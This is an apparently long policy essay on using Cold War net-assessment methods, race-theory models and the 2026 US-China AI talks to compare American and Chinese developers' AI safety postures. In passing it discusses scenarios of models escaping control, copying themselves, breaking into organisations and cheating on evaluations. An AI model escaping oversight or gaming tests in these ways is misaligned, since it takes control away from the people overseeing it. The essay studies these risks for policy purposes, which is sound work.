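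The comparison is still looser than one between countries. The same company pays for both kinds of work, the same researcher sometimes does both, and there is no common unit for measuring them. Safety work also has no strategy of its own, so much of what net assessors know about how rivals react to each other doesn't apply.

An assessor could also treat the AI system itself as the rival, asking what it seems to pursue and how it responds to controls. But a new model has no known history or institutions, so the assessor would lack the kind of long record of habits and budget fights that Marshall used to explain Soviet behaviour.

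### The Net Evaluation Subcommittee

The US government has assessed a shared catastrophe before, through the National Security Council's Net Evaluation Subcommittee, whose yearly "score" for a nuclear war left Marshall wanting to know more. The subcommittee grew out of temporary groups from 1953 and 1954, became permanent in 1955 and lasted until early 1965. Outsiders knew almost nothing about it until presidential libraries began to declassify its papers in the 1980s and 1990s. Most of its story comes from the National Security Archive's *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs* (2014), which collects summaries of its reports.

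President Eisenhower's directive in the National Security Council's *A Net Evaluation Subcommittee* (1958) gave the subcommittee unusual authority. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff led it, and its members included the heads of the CIA, the Atomic Energy Commission and civil defence. It could ask any agency for information, subject to security rules, and members who disagreed with a report were to say so in its footnotes. Each year the subcommittee estimated how a nuclear war about three years ahead would affect the United States and, more roughly, the Soviet Union.

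| Report | Year of the imagined war | American deaths | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 1960 | 46 or 85 million, depending on the readiness of air defences | Both countries devastated |
| 1958 | 1961 | 50 million | "Balance of strength" favours the United States |
| 1959 | 1962 | 60 million within a year | Soviet Union suffers more |
| 1961 | 1963 | 48 to 71 million at first | Destruction too vast to assess accurately |
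| 1962 | 1965 | Millions | "Net balance" favours the United States |
| 1963 | 1964 to 1968 | 63 to 134 million | Neither side escapes very severe damage |

The last annual report had the clearest method. The 1953 group had wanted to run a full wargame but didn't have time. Ten years later, according to the Net Evaluation Subcommittee's *Oral Report* (1963), the staff played out two wars for each year from 1964 to 1968, one with the Soviet Union attacking first and one with the United States doing so. To make the years comparable, they kept each side's strategy, alertness, warning and targeting approach the same and varied only the forces and weapons. A Pentagon computing centre then calculated the deaths and the damage to industry.

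When the Soviets struck first, American deaths rose from 93 million in the 1964 war to 134 million in the 1968 war, while Soviet deaths stayed at about 140 million. When the United States struck first in the 1964 war, the number of Soviet weapons that got through fell by about three-quarters, from 409 to 108, but American deaths fell by only about a third, to 63 million.

The United States finished every one of these wars with larger nuclear forces than the Soviet Union. An assessment of only which side was ahead would have been correct but almost useless to the president. Kennedy had asked for an emphasis on damage to the United States, and the Net Evaluation Subcommittee concluded that no weapons of the kinds then planned would reduce that damage to an acceptable level.

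The staff also tested possible remedies. In one study they assumed that 23 American cities had a missile defence. If the Soviets fired enough warheads to exhaust the defence and then hit the cities directly, 63 million of the 69 million people there would die, and fallout shelters would make little difference. If the Soviets instead exploded 136 large warheads outside the defended areas and let the fallout drift in, 47 million would die without shelters, and shelters would save 30 million of them. An official could learn from this which precautions worked against which attack, and that defending the cities alone would not be enough.

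### What did the presidents do with it?

Kaplan, in *The End of Victory*, credits the subcommittee's studies with giving presidents key information for their decisions. But those decisions didn't always lead to restraint. After the 1958 briefing, Eisenhower said there was "a human limit" to the devastation people could endure, and he saw no need to pulverise the Soviet Union completely. He asked which targets would best deter an attack. The resulting study recommended a mix of military and urban targets, with a 90% chance of damaging each one. It became a basis for the first comprehensive American nuclear war plan, which Eisenhower's science adviser thought excessive.

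The 1963 report led Kennedy to conclude that the two countries had reached a "nuclear stalemate" and that striking first no longer offered an advantage, but the war plan still included an option to do so.

The subcommittee ended after its staff studied a possible crisis in Western Europe and implied that defending the region without nuclear weapons would be harder than McNamara had suggested. James Goodby, who worked on the study, told the National Security Archive that McNamara became visibly angry during the briefing and the next day proposed abolishing the subcommittee. In his memorandum to President Johnson, McNamara gave duplicated work as the only reason. That may have been partly true, since the annual studies had begun to repeat themselves, but the timing suggests that the findings also contributed to the subcommittee's end.

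### How far does the precedent reach?

An AI version could copy the design of the 1963 study. Its staff would take the most capable models expected in each of the next few years and imagine two cases of lost control, one starting inside an American company and the other in an openly released Chinese model. They would hold the authorities' response constant and vary the models' ability, the number of copies and the time before anyone noticed. They could measure the damage by the number of organisations broken into and the days needed to stop the last copy. Side studies could test whether detecting the problem twice as fast would help more than halving the number of copies.

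The results would be much less reliable than the subcommittee's, which were already uncertain. Its staff knew roughly what a nuclear explosion does, but they could be badly wrong about how many there would be. According to the Center for Public Integrity, in the 1958 report Soviet missiles carried 234 warheads to American soil in 1961, but experts now think the Soviet Union had only 10 such missiles that year. Even the damage was hard to estimate. *The Effects of Nuclear War*, a later report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, compared several sets of casualty estimates and concluded that they could not be combined into a best estimate. For AI, the break-ins of 2026 provide a little evidence about small incidents and none about catastrophes.

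The wars in the subcommittee's annual studies also all began because a government chose to attack. General Leon Johnson, its last director, thought the stalemate made nuclear war "impossible if rational men control governments". Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, doubted this, because each side might push too far if it believed the other would never use its weapons. Johnson's reassurance is even weaker for alignment risk, since a model could cause a disaster even if rational people ran both governments. The subcommittee's work is therefore a good precedent for measuring damage to both sides, but it offers little help in explaining how an accident starts.

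Studying a catastrophe can also look like planning one. The American Prospect (1994) treated Kennedy's 1961 briefing as an assessment of plans for an American first strike. The National Security Archive disputes this because the report described a Soviet surprise attack and American retaliation, and because other parts of the government wrote the war plans. An office that studied how models escape would face the same suspicion, especially if it kept its work secret.

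### Models change faster than assessments

ONA could spend six to eight years on a full assessment. The review *Assessing "Reflections on Net Assessment"*, in Divergent Options, recommends a book of Marshall's reflections to readers who need to think about China in decades instead of deployment cycles. Thinking in decades makes sense for navies, but an AI model can have a successor within months. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and its successor in August.

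An assessment could quickly become outdated. CAISI estimates that Chinese models are six to eight months behind the best American ones. If an assessment of the American models took a year to write, Chinese developers would probably have matched those models before anyone read it.

Long extrapolations don't help either. The AI Futures Project estimated that the length of software tasks AI can complete was doubling about every four months. Over a six-year assessment, that would be 18 doublings, or roughly a 260,000-fold increase. That figure isn't credible, but nobody knows when the trend will slow, so an assessor can't project it years ahead as they could a shipbuilding programme.

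Brundage sees a further danger in this speed because he thinks AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months, leaving little time to work out what the other side is doing. Cold War officials had years to develop ideas such as mutually assured destruction and to build contacts between the two militaries.

The Net Evaluation Subcommittee worked faster than ONA. Eisenhower's directive required it to write an extra report, besides its annual one, whenever a change would significantly alter what the Soviet Union could do to the United States. The directive also limited turnover among staff from the armed services and the CIA to half in any year. An AI office could use both rules, so that a break-in by an escaped agent or a sudden jump in capability would trigger a new report from people who already knew the subject.

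### Which trends are slow enough?

Chip supply and electric power are the best candidates for a long assessment. Chip factories and power stations take years to build, so an assessor can already see much of what each country will have in two or three years. Sarah Kreps, in her chapter of the volume with Brundage, writes that governments can verify AI development without intrusive inspections by tracking computing power, auditing hardware and looking for characteristic patterns of energy use. Brundage expects computing power to be the main limit on states that steal American models, because they would need it to adapt and run the models. But rules can change faster than factories, as the export controls on Anthropic's models showed.

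Institutions also change fairly slowly. China's regulators have enforced political censorship for years, and American federal testing still depends on developers' consent. Companies' security seems to improve slowly as well. Brundage cites a RAND study that found frontier developers were years away from reliably stopping skilled government hackers. An assessor could reasonably assume that this weakness would outlast several generations of models.

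AI companies' incentives change faster than Soviet ministries did, but more slowly than AI models do. A developer that needs to impress investors this year will probably need to next year too. Its promises are less durable than its incentives. The leading American companies, for example, have weakened their commitments to pause.

Most direct evidence about alignment changes too quickly for a long assessment. Cheating rates, refusals, resistance to hijacking and evaluation awareness can shift from one model to the next. An assessor can record and date them, but would be unwise to assume they will hold for a year.

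Fast releases do have one advantage for studying organisations. A company that releases five models a year has to decide five times whether to delay for a safety problem, and each decision is evidence about its habits. Marshall had far fewer chances to watch the Soviet air force choose a new bomber. An assessor could track how long each company takes to notice an incident, whether its first account proves accurate, and whether it fixes known flaws before the next release. These habits might last through many generations of models, at least until AI systems start making the decisions themselves.

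Only tests of the next model itself could show whether it is misaligned, and the testers may have just a few weeks. The slow trends would not reveal this, since chips and power limit how large the model can be and incentives affect how hard its developer will look for problems. But testers could at least learn from a long assessment which companies tend to miss which kinds of problem. The assessment should also specify when to revisit each finding. A finding about the capability gap might need revisiting when either country releases a new leading model, while one about how a company handles bad news could hold until its leadership or owners change.

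## Could comparing rivals' safety make an AI race more dangerous?

Officials who read a net assessment may act on it, and their rivals may react. If an American office reported that Chinese developers were catching up and cutting corners on safety, American developers could use the report as a reason to cut corners too. Economists and political scientists have built mathematical models of this problem, and in the best known of them, competitors who know more about each other can take bigger risks.

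### A race in which caution costs speed

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, with all values equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works, whatever safety levels the losers chose.

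| Outcome | Payoff to a team |
|---|---|
| It wins and its AI works | 1 |
| A rival wins and the rival's AI works | 1 − *e* |
| The winner causes a disaster | 0 |

The letter *e* stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, and a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows both capabilities, and the leader is ahead by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the laggard can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *D*. Its AI would then work with a probability of about *s* − *D*, so overtaking is worth that much to it. Staying behind is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, because the leader's AI works with probability *s* and the laggard values that success at 1 − *e*. The laggard therefore stays behind as long as

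*s* − *D* ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *D*/*e*.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses a safety level of *D*/*e*, capped at 1. Armstrong and colleagues give this formula.

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. If enmity is only 0.4, safety rises to 0.75 and the chance of disaster falls to 25%. The laggard would have to cut its safety to 0.45 to overtake that leader, and it would gain nothing by doing so, because staying behind is also worth 0.45 (0.6 × 0.75). If the leader chose a safety of 0.9, the laggard could overtake at 0.6, which is better than the 0.54 it would get by staying behind.

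Under the formula, a bad assessment could also do harm. A leader with an enmity of 0.4 who wrongly believed that its lead was 0.1 would choose a safety level of 0.25, which would triple the chance of disaster to 75%.

Accurate news that a rival is careless could have a similar effect, because in this model teams move faster when they take less care. Suppose the leader learned that the laggard had cut its safety to 0.2 instead of 0.45. The leader would have to cut its own safety from 0.75 to 0.5 to stay ahead. It would choose to do so because it values winning at 0.5 more than a win by the laggard, which is worth only 0.6 × 0.2, or 0.12, to the leader.

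### Why can knowing more raise the danger?

Armstrong and colleagues compare three situations. In one, two teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, so each has an even chance of winning. If a team cuts its safety level *s* by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*. But the cut also lowers the team's expected payoff by ε/2, because the team would win half the time anyway, now with a less safe AI. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = μ/(2*e*).

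If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses a safety level of *x*/(1 + *e*), up to a maximum of 1, so weaker teams take more risk. If both teams know both capabilities, the leader chooses a safety level of *D*/*e*, as above.

Putting some values into their formulas for two teams gives these chances of disaster. A higher μ means ability matters more relative to cutting corners.

| μ | Enmity | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know both capabilities |
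|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0% | 52% | 35% |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0% | 16% | 19% |

When teams know only their own capability, the danger comes from weak teams, and a weak team wins only if the other is weak too. When teams also know each other's capability, even two strong teams will take large risks if they are nearly level. As μ grows, the chance that both teams are weak falls much faster than the chance that they are nearly level. Doubling μ from 2 to 4 therefore cuts the risk to a quarter when teams know only their own capability, but only to about half when they know each other's too.

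The abstract overstates the paper's results. According to the abstract, danger increases the more teams know about each other, but in the fourth row of the table, two teams that know everything are safer than two that know only their own strength. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge this exception in the body of the paper. Ignorance is always safest in their model, but no government can choose it, because developers already know a good deal about their own abilities.

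### When does information help?

In that model the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. If one state's score is ahead of its rival's by *k*, its chance of winning is

1 / (1 + exp(−*mk*)),

which is the same curve CAISI used to estimate whether a model would solve a task. The number *m* is the race's "decisiveness". With *k* at 0.3, the chance of winning is 57% if *m* is 1, 86% if *m* is 6 and over 99% if *m* is 20. If *m* grows without limit, luck disappears and the leader's safety is *D*/*e* again.

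Whether states are safer knowing each other's capabilities depends on *m*. In an example with an enmity of 0.9 and μ at 1.44, this knowledge reduces the danger if *m* is below about 6 and increases it if *m* is higher. When *m* is low, luck matters a lot, so two rivals that know they are evenly matched gain little by cutting corners and stop. A weak state that knows only its own strength is slower to become careful.

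A government would therefore want to know how decisive the AI race is, but nobody can measure that directly. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that people probably treat a race as more decisive when they expect rapid progress. In 2023 they cited experts who thought transformative AI was decades away, and they warned against hype about its arrival. Expectations have changed a great deal since, so their finding is less reassuring now. But Chinese developers have trailed American ones for months at a time and still attracted many users, which suggests that a small lead doesn't win everything.

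The effect of public knowledge also depends on the size of the gap. It makes near-equals more reckless, but it can persuade a state that is far behind not to race. Emery-Xu and colleagues give two historical examples. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 showed the Americans that their rival was slightly ahead in space, and they hurried their own satellite into orbit within four months. Argentina and Brazil knew how far behind the nuclear powers they were and stayed out of the nuclear race. These examples illustrate the model but don't test it, because each could have other explanations.

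Even a large gap may not be safe if the rivals are hostile enough. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) uses a related model and finds that if the two sides are only moderately adversarial, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard holds back from a risky technology unless it catches up. The finding does not cover a laggard that is both capable and very hostile.

There is also some evidence from a 2026 experiment in which people played a simplified AI race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports no significant link between players' general taste for risk and their later unsafe choices, after accounting for their position in the race and what had happened so far. An official should therefore be careful about telling a developer that it is losing, even if it is true. No one knows how well a game predicts the behaviour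 of a company with billions of dollars at stake.

### Races that leave time to react

In both of the main models, each side chooses its level of safety once. Real developers can adjust when they see what a rival is doing, which makes information more useful.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*, where 1 is the fastest a firm can go. If the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a risk of disaster that would end their profits. A firm's profits grow with its own capability at a rate α and shrink with its rival's at a rate β. The result depends on λ, which summarises how dangerous racing is:

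- If λ is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms can't keep to a safe pace.
- If λ is between that and (1 − *g*)α, they may either race or pace themselves, depending on what each expects of the other.
- If λ is above (1 − *g*)α, racing forever no longer makes sense for them, but pacing does.

In one example, α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is one half, so the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1. Both outcomes are possible when λ is 0.9, which lies between them. Two level firms would each get a payoff of 0.4 if both paced themselves and about 0.345 if both raced. But a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing does slightly worse than if it raced too, so each firm needs some reason to believe that the other will slow down.

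Knowing the rival's capabilities can supply that reason. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that can hide a new model for some time before releasing it. In much of the middle range, pacing lasts only if the hidden period is short enough, because a longer one lets a cheating firm build a bigger lead before anyone notices. They wrote about profit-seeking companies but think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

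Information about capability is dangerous when it leads a rival to conclude that a gamble is worth taking, but it is useful for showing rivals that nobody is cheating. That reassurance requires both sides to be able to see each other's capabilities, and each to know that the other can. A classified American assessment of Chinese models would not be enough, because Beijing would learn nothing about American models. The most important information would be about models that companies use internally, since anyone can already test the released ones.

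### The bomber and missile gaps

The United States twice overestimated the Soviet Union in the 1950s and built more weapons as a result. In the middle of the decade, American intelligence expected the Soviets to build hundreds of long-range bombers. At a 1955 air show, the Soviets had reportedly flown the same few planes past the crowd more than once, so observers overcounted them. Congress voted extra money for American bombers before photographs from U-2 spy planes convinced officials that this "bomber gap" did not exist.

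In October 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviets could have hundreds as early as 1959. When the Americans discovered in 1961 that this "missile gap" did not exist, they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviets had four, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, who think credible information about Soviet forces might have prevented the race.

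That may be true, but their figures also suggest a less hopeful reading. The United States had more than 1,000 of these missiles by 1965, so it built nearly all of them after it knew the gap was false. Factories had contracts by then, and the Air Force had plans it wanted to complete. An assessment that corrects an exaggerated fear probably has to arrive before organisations start to depend on that fear.

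Both gaps were failures of comparison, but they are not a reason for governments to stop comparing. Khrushchev's boast worked because few Americans could check it. Z.ai's claims about its models have had less chance to cause a panic because CAISI can check them. The danger is greater with models that nobody outside the company can test.

### Does safety cost enough to decide a race?

All these models assume that a developer gains something by skipping precautions. If the gain is tiny, a rival's carelessness gives the developer no reason to be careless too.

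Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a blog post with figures from about 2025, makes this argument using cost estimates. The safety laws then being discussed mostly required the largest companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test for catastrophic abilities and report the results. The post estimates that the tests would cost a company about $25 million, while training a future model would cost at least $25 billion. People at AI companies told its author that staff, complexity and delay would raise the total to perhaps 1% of training costs. Another round of rules might add 1% more. If the United States had ten times as much computing power as China, rules costing 2% would leave it with the equivalent of 9.8 times as much.

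The post estimates that a tenfold advantage in computing power is worth one to two years. If each doubling is worth the same amount of time, losing 2% would set the United States back three to six days. Decisions about chips matter far more. The post cites projections that the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 without smuggling, about 10 times as much with it, and only about twice as much if Washington allowed sales of better chips to China. But AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department later tightened its restrictions again, in November, and that they now cover Chinese companies' use of chips in overseas data centres.

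This argument convincingly rebuts the claim that modest safety laws would hand China victory, but it is weaker for safety measures in general, because their main burden is usually delay. A check that held back a new American model for 30 days would use up an eighth to a sixth of the American lead of six to eight months, or less if the company could keep working on its next model in the meantime. Stronger precautions would cause longer delays. If AI has doubled the speed of a developer's research, keeping it out of that research for three months while staff investigated a flaw would set the developer back about six weeks.

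Safety measures can also help a country compete. Astral Codex Ten points out that securing a data centre against an escaping model also secures it against spies, and that tracking AI chips would make them harder to smuggle. A small rule now might prevent an accident that would lead to much harsher rules later.

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a high μ means that safety precautions slow a developer only slightly. If μ were 50, the chance of disaster would be only about 2%, even between bitter enemies who knew everything about each other. An assessor might therefore do more good by measuring how much each precaution slows development than by measuring exactly who is ahead. A developer that learned a test would delay it by two days would have little reason to skip it.

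### Exploiting a careless rival

If an assessment found that Chinese developers test too little for loss of control, an American official trained on Cold War strategy might want to exploit this weakness. Washington could warn foreign customers against Chinese models, or press Chinese developers harder in the hope that they would make mistakes. It could also look for a cost-imposing strategy like the one ONA thought American bombers offered against Soviet air defence.

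But a rival's AI accident could harm everyone. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a loser's carelessness is harmless because only the winner uses the technology. Emery-Xu and colleagues instead let both sides contribute to the risk. In the earlier example, the leader's safety was 0.75 and the laggard's was 0.45. If both counted equally, overall safety would be 0.6 and the chance of disaster would be 40% instead of 25%. Both sides would then cut their safety further, because each would get only part of the benefit of its own caution. This version fits 2026 better, because Chinese developers release their models whether or not they are winning.

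Pressure can also make the leader less safe. Because the leader's safety is its lead divided by enmity (*D*/*e*), a policy that widens the lead helps only if it raises enmity by a smaller proportion. If new export controls increased the lead from 0.3 to 0.36 but raised enmity from 0.4 to 0.6, safety would fall from 0.75 to 0.6. Nobody can measure enmity this precisely, but an official proposing a new restriction should at least have to consider it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which officials accept a double-digit risk of losing control because falling behind a rival seems intolerable. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that a state could also lose much of its lead through hostile operations less ambitious than stealing a model's weights.

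Some ways of imposing costs would be fairly harmless. If CAISI published evidence that a Chinese model was easy to hijack, foreign customers might refuse to buy it until the developer fixed the problem. The developer would have to spend money, and everyone who used the model would be safer. With AI, unlike with Soviet air defence, the best outcome is for the rival to spend its money on something useful. Chip controls are harder to judge. They slow Chinese developers down, which could give everyone more time, but they may also leave them less computing power for testing.

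### Helping a careless rival

The opposite response is to help the rival become more careful. American developers could share tests, monitoring methods and accounts of their failures, so that Chinese developers could make their systems safer with less effort. The two governments could also agree on limits.

How well sharing testing methods with a rival works depends on why the rival is careless, which a net assessment is supposed to find out. If Chinese developers don't know what to test for, American methods would help. If they are cutting corners because they are afraid of falling further behind, they may take the methods and keep cutting corners. They might need assurance that American companies would slow down as well.

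Sharing also has risks. A technique that makes an agent follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product, and a developer that saves money on safety can spend it on moving faster. Accounts of past incidents are probably a good place to start, because developers can learn from them which failures to look for without improving their models much. But shared methods are unlikely to be enough to prevent a race by themselves. Fudenberg and Koh find that faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, but in one version of their model, racing remained possible even when safety research advanced almost as fast as the firms could.

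*The IAEA Solution* considers a more formal bargain, loosely like the one that gives countries access to civilian nuclear technology. The laggard gives up one dangerous kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact must be self-enforcing, meaning that each side does better by keeping it than by breaking it. When the rewards of being first are high, whether the pact meets this condition depends on how far apart the two sides are. Measuring that gap would therefore help negotiators as well as people who want to win the race.

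### The talks of 2026

The United States and China are now testing whether rivals can cooperate on AI while they compete. Their leaders discussed limits on AI in Beijing in May but signed nothing, as Stan (2026) recalled in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House calling the dialogue a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council calling it an "AI Dialogue". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

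Before the visit, according to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators said that Washington had asked for the talks because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand. A government will hesitate to propose safety talks if its rivals treat the offer as a confession of weakness. An American assessment that publicly ranked China as careless could make this worse, because Chinese officials who then accepted help would seem to be admitting that the assessment was right.

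Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump warned regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi wanted AI to stay under human control. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on minimum guardrails. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, described the clearest of these the next day, when he told CNBC that both leaders wanted humans involved in any major military action. This limit is worth having, but it covers how governments use AI, and a badly aligned model could cause harm without anyone ordering an attack.

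Bessent also said that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, AsiaOne reported. He insisted that competition would not affect the military agreement. He may be right, since the agreement requires little of either side. Measures that would slow a developer down will be harder to protect from competition. The new chip restrictions came in the same week as the summit. China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) describes both a threat of countermeasures from China's Commerce Ministry and a pledge by the two sides to cooperate more on AI.

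The incident channel has more to do with alignment risk than the military agreement. If a company lost control of an agent, its government could use the channel to warn the other government before the agent reached that country's networks. It could also explain what went wrong, so developers in both countries could look for the same flaw. But a government that reports an accident honestly gives its rival evidence of carelessness, which the rival could use to win customers or justify new restrictions. Each side will probably wait to see how the other treats the first report. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could make reporting less risky by agreeing that neither government will use such a report against the other.

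## Which part of government could do this, and would its findings be used?

A net assessment of safety postures needs someone who can use both intelligence on Chinese developers and evidence from American ones. An American intelligence officer may be able to read a Chinese developer's emails but usually has no right to read an American developer's, and a government scientist who tests American models may never see the Chinese emails. Marshall had a similar problem when the armed services hid their weaknesses from his office, but his evidence about the American side belonged to the government, while much of the evidence about American AI belongs to private companies.

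### What would the office need?

A net assessment would need secret information about foreign developers, because Chinese companies publish little about how they test and contain their models. In a report for the Institute for Progress, *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) recommend that the NSA, the CIA and the FBI collect more intelligence from Chinese regulators, company executives, research leaders and company computer systems. Staff from the three agencies who work on Chinese technology would work in the same building under one boss, and analysts could read the raw intelligence instead of summaries. Among other things, the staff would look for signs that developers were breaking their commitments on managing risk. This is closer to a study of safety postures than most proposals for spying on Chinese AI, which focus on chips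 and capabilities.

The office would also need American developers' internal records, such as incident logs, tests of unreleased models and figures on how much computing power goes to safety work. The government currently mostly has to ask for these, because the White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, left access voluntary.

The government has used stronger powers before. According to Fist and colleagues, in January 2024 it invoked the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industry and national defence, to gather information privately from frontier developers. That September it proposed a rule to make the reporting permanent, but never finalised it. A bill introduced in July 2026, the FRONTIER Act, would require developers to send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their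 models internally, and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. An assessor with access to those reports would know a good deal more than one who relied on system cards.

Whichever part of government does this would need staff who can tell whether a developer's test was any good, and most people with that skill work for developers. Anyone hired would also need a security clearance, which can take many months. Rosen and Covino suggest a reserve of experts whom the government vets in advance and can call up in a crisis. Such a reserve would help in an emergency like the Hugging Face attack, but would be less useful for a study that needs people to follow the same companies for years.

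The last two needs, distance from policy and a senior reader who wants the answer, are hard to meet together. An office that helps write a policy will be reluctant to report that it is failing. Staying out of policy lets the office be more honest, but busy officials may not read its reports. Marshall's group in the Nixon White House was close to power and still achieved almost nothing for over a year. It began to matter when Schlesinger, who wanted its work, became defense secretary.

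### Why don't intelligence agencies assess their own side?

The intelligence agencies already have the secrets about China, which is a reason to put the office in one of them, but American law keeps them away from most of what American companies do. The National Security Act of 1947 denied the CIA police powers and any role in internal security. Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981, lets intelligence agencies collect information about Americans, including most American companies, only under rules that the attorney general has approved.

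Those rules let agencies use information that is public or that a company agrees to provide. An analyst could read Anthropic's system cards and anything else Anthropic volunteered, but couldn't secretly obtain its incident logs just to make a fair comparison with Z.ai's. The NSA already tests American models on this basis. Its director uses classified tests of their hacking ability to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models" under the June order. The law would probably allow similar tests for alignment.

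Custom may be the greater obstacle. Intelligence analysts are supposed to describe the world to policymakers without judging the policymakers' choices. Suppose an analyst found that Chinese developers had cut back their safety testing because American chip controls left them short of computing power. That would be an ordinary, if unwelcome, finding about China. But a net assessment would also need to cover American developers. If the analyst found that they had cut back too, and that Washington's voluntary approach had made it easy for them, the report would become a judgment on American companies and on the president.

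The custom makes sense because an agency with no policy to defend has less reason to slant its conclusions. President Trump weakened that protection in October 2026 when he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a White House task force on AI called the Super Intelligence Force. *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) described the job as leading broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy. *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026) reported that the task force has concentrated on using existing law to get AI companies to behave responsibly. Clayton may also let industry leaders set up their own body for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026).

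If Clayton did approve such a body and it worked badly, his own analysts would have to tell him so. But he could act on the news the same day, and few intelligence analysts have ever had a reader who could do that.

### The Pentagon's steering committee

Congress has already ordered one assessment that overlaps with this subject. Section 1535 of the defence act for fiscal 2026 told the defense secretary to create an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by April 1, 2026. The text, in U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), gives the committee six duties:

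- write a policy for how the Pentagon should evaluate, adopt and govern AI more advanced than any that exists now
- analyse where AI models and the technologies behind them are heading
- assess how adversaries might develop and use AI
- analyse how advanced AI would affect the Pentagon's own networks and commanders
- develop a strategy for overseeing such AI, including whether people could override it
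- study the threat from adversaries' AI and find ways to counter it

The deputy defense secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee. Its other named members include the second-ranking officers of the armed services, four under secretaries and the Pentagon's AI chief. The committee must meet at least once every three months, and the deputy secretary must report its findings to Congress by January 31, 2027. The committee's legal authority ends on December 31, 2027.

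The committee would examine only part of the American side. Its duty to consider whether people can override an AI system bears directly on alignment risk, and the Pentagon is a very large user of AI agents. But none of its six duties requires it to examine how carefully American companies build the models the Pentagon buys. The committee is also not separate from policymaking, since its first duty is to write a policy.

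It isn't clear that the committee has met. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, found no public sign by June 30, 2026 that the Pentagon had set it up or held a meeting. The law doesn't require the Pentagon to announce either, so the lack of an announcement proves little. Six weeks after the deadline, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, gave a House subcommittee his *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026). He reported that 1.2 million people had used the department's main AI platform and that the department had deployed more than 60,000 AI agents. It is not encouraging that he didn't mention the committee, since the law makes him a member.

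Even if it started on time, it might meet only three or four times before the report is due. Basumallik and colleagues point out that Congress gave it no staff or budget of its own, and they worry that its very senior members will delegate the work to people who can write a report but can't settle disagreements. But they see some value in a deadline that forces the Pentagon to think about the subject at all.

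The Pentagon had also taken a position before the committee could begin. Its January 2026 AI strategy told staff to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026) contrasts this strategy, which created a board to remove barriers to speed, with the more cautious parts of the defence act. The committee is made up of officials who have to carry out the strategy, so it is not well placed to find the strategy wrong. The strategy may still be right about some military uses, where a slow system can get people killed.

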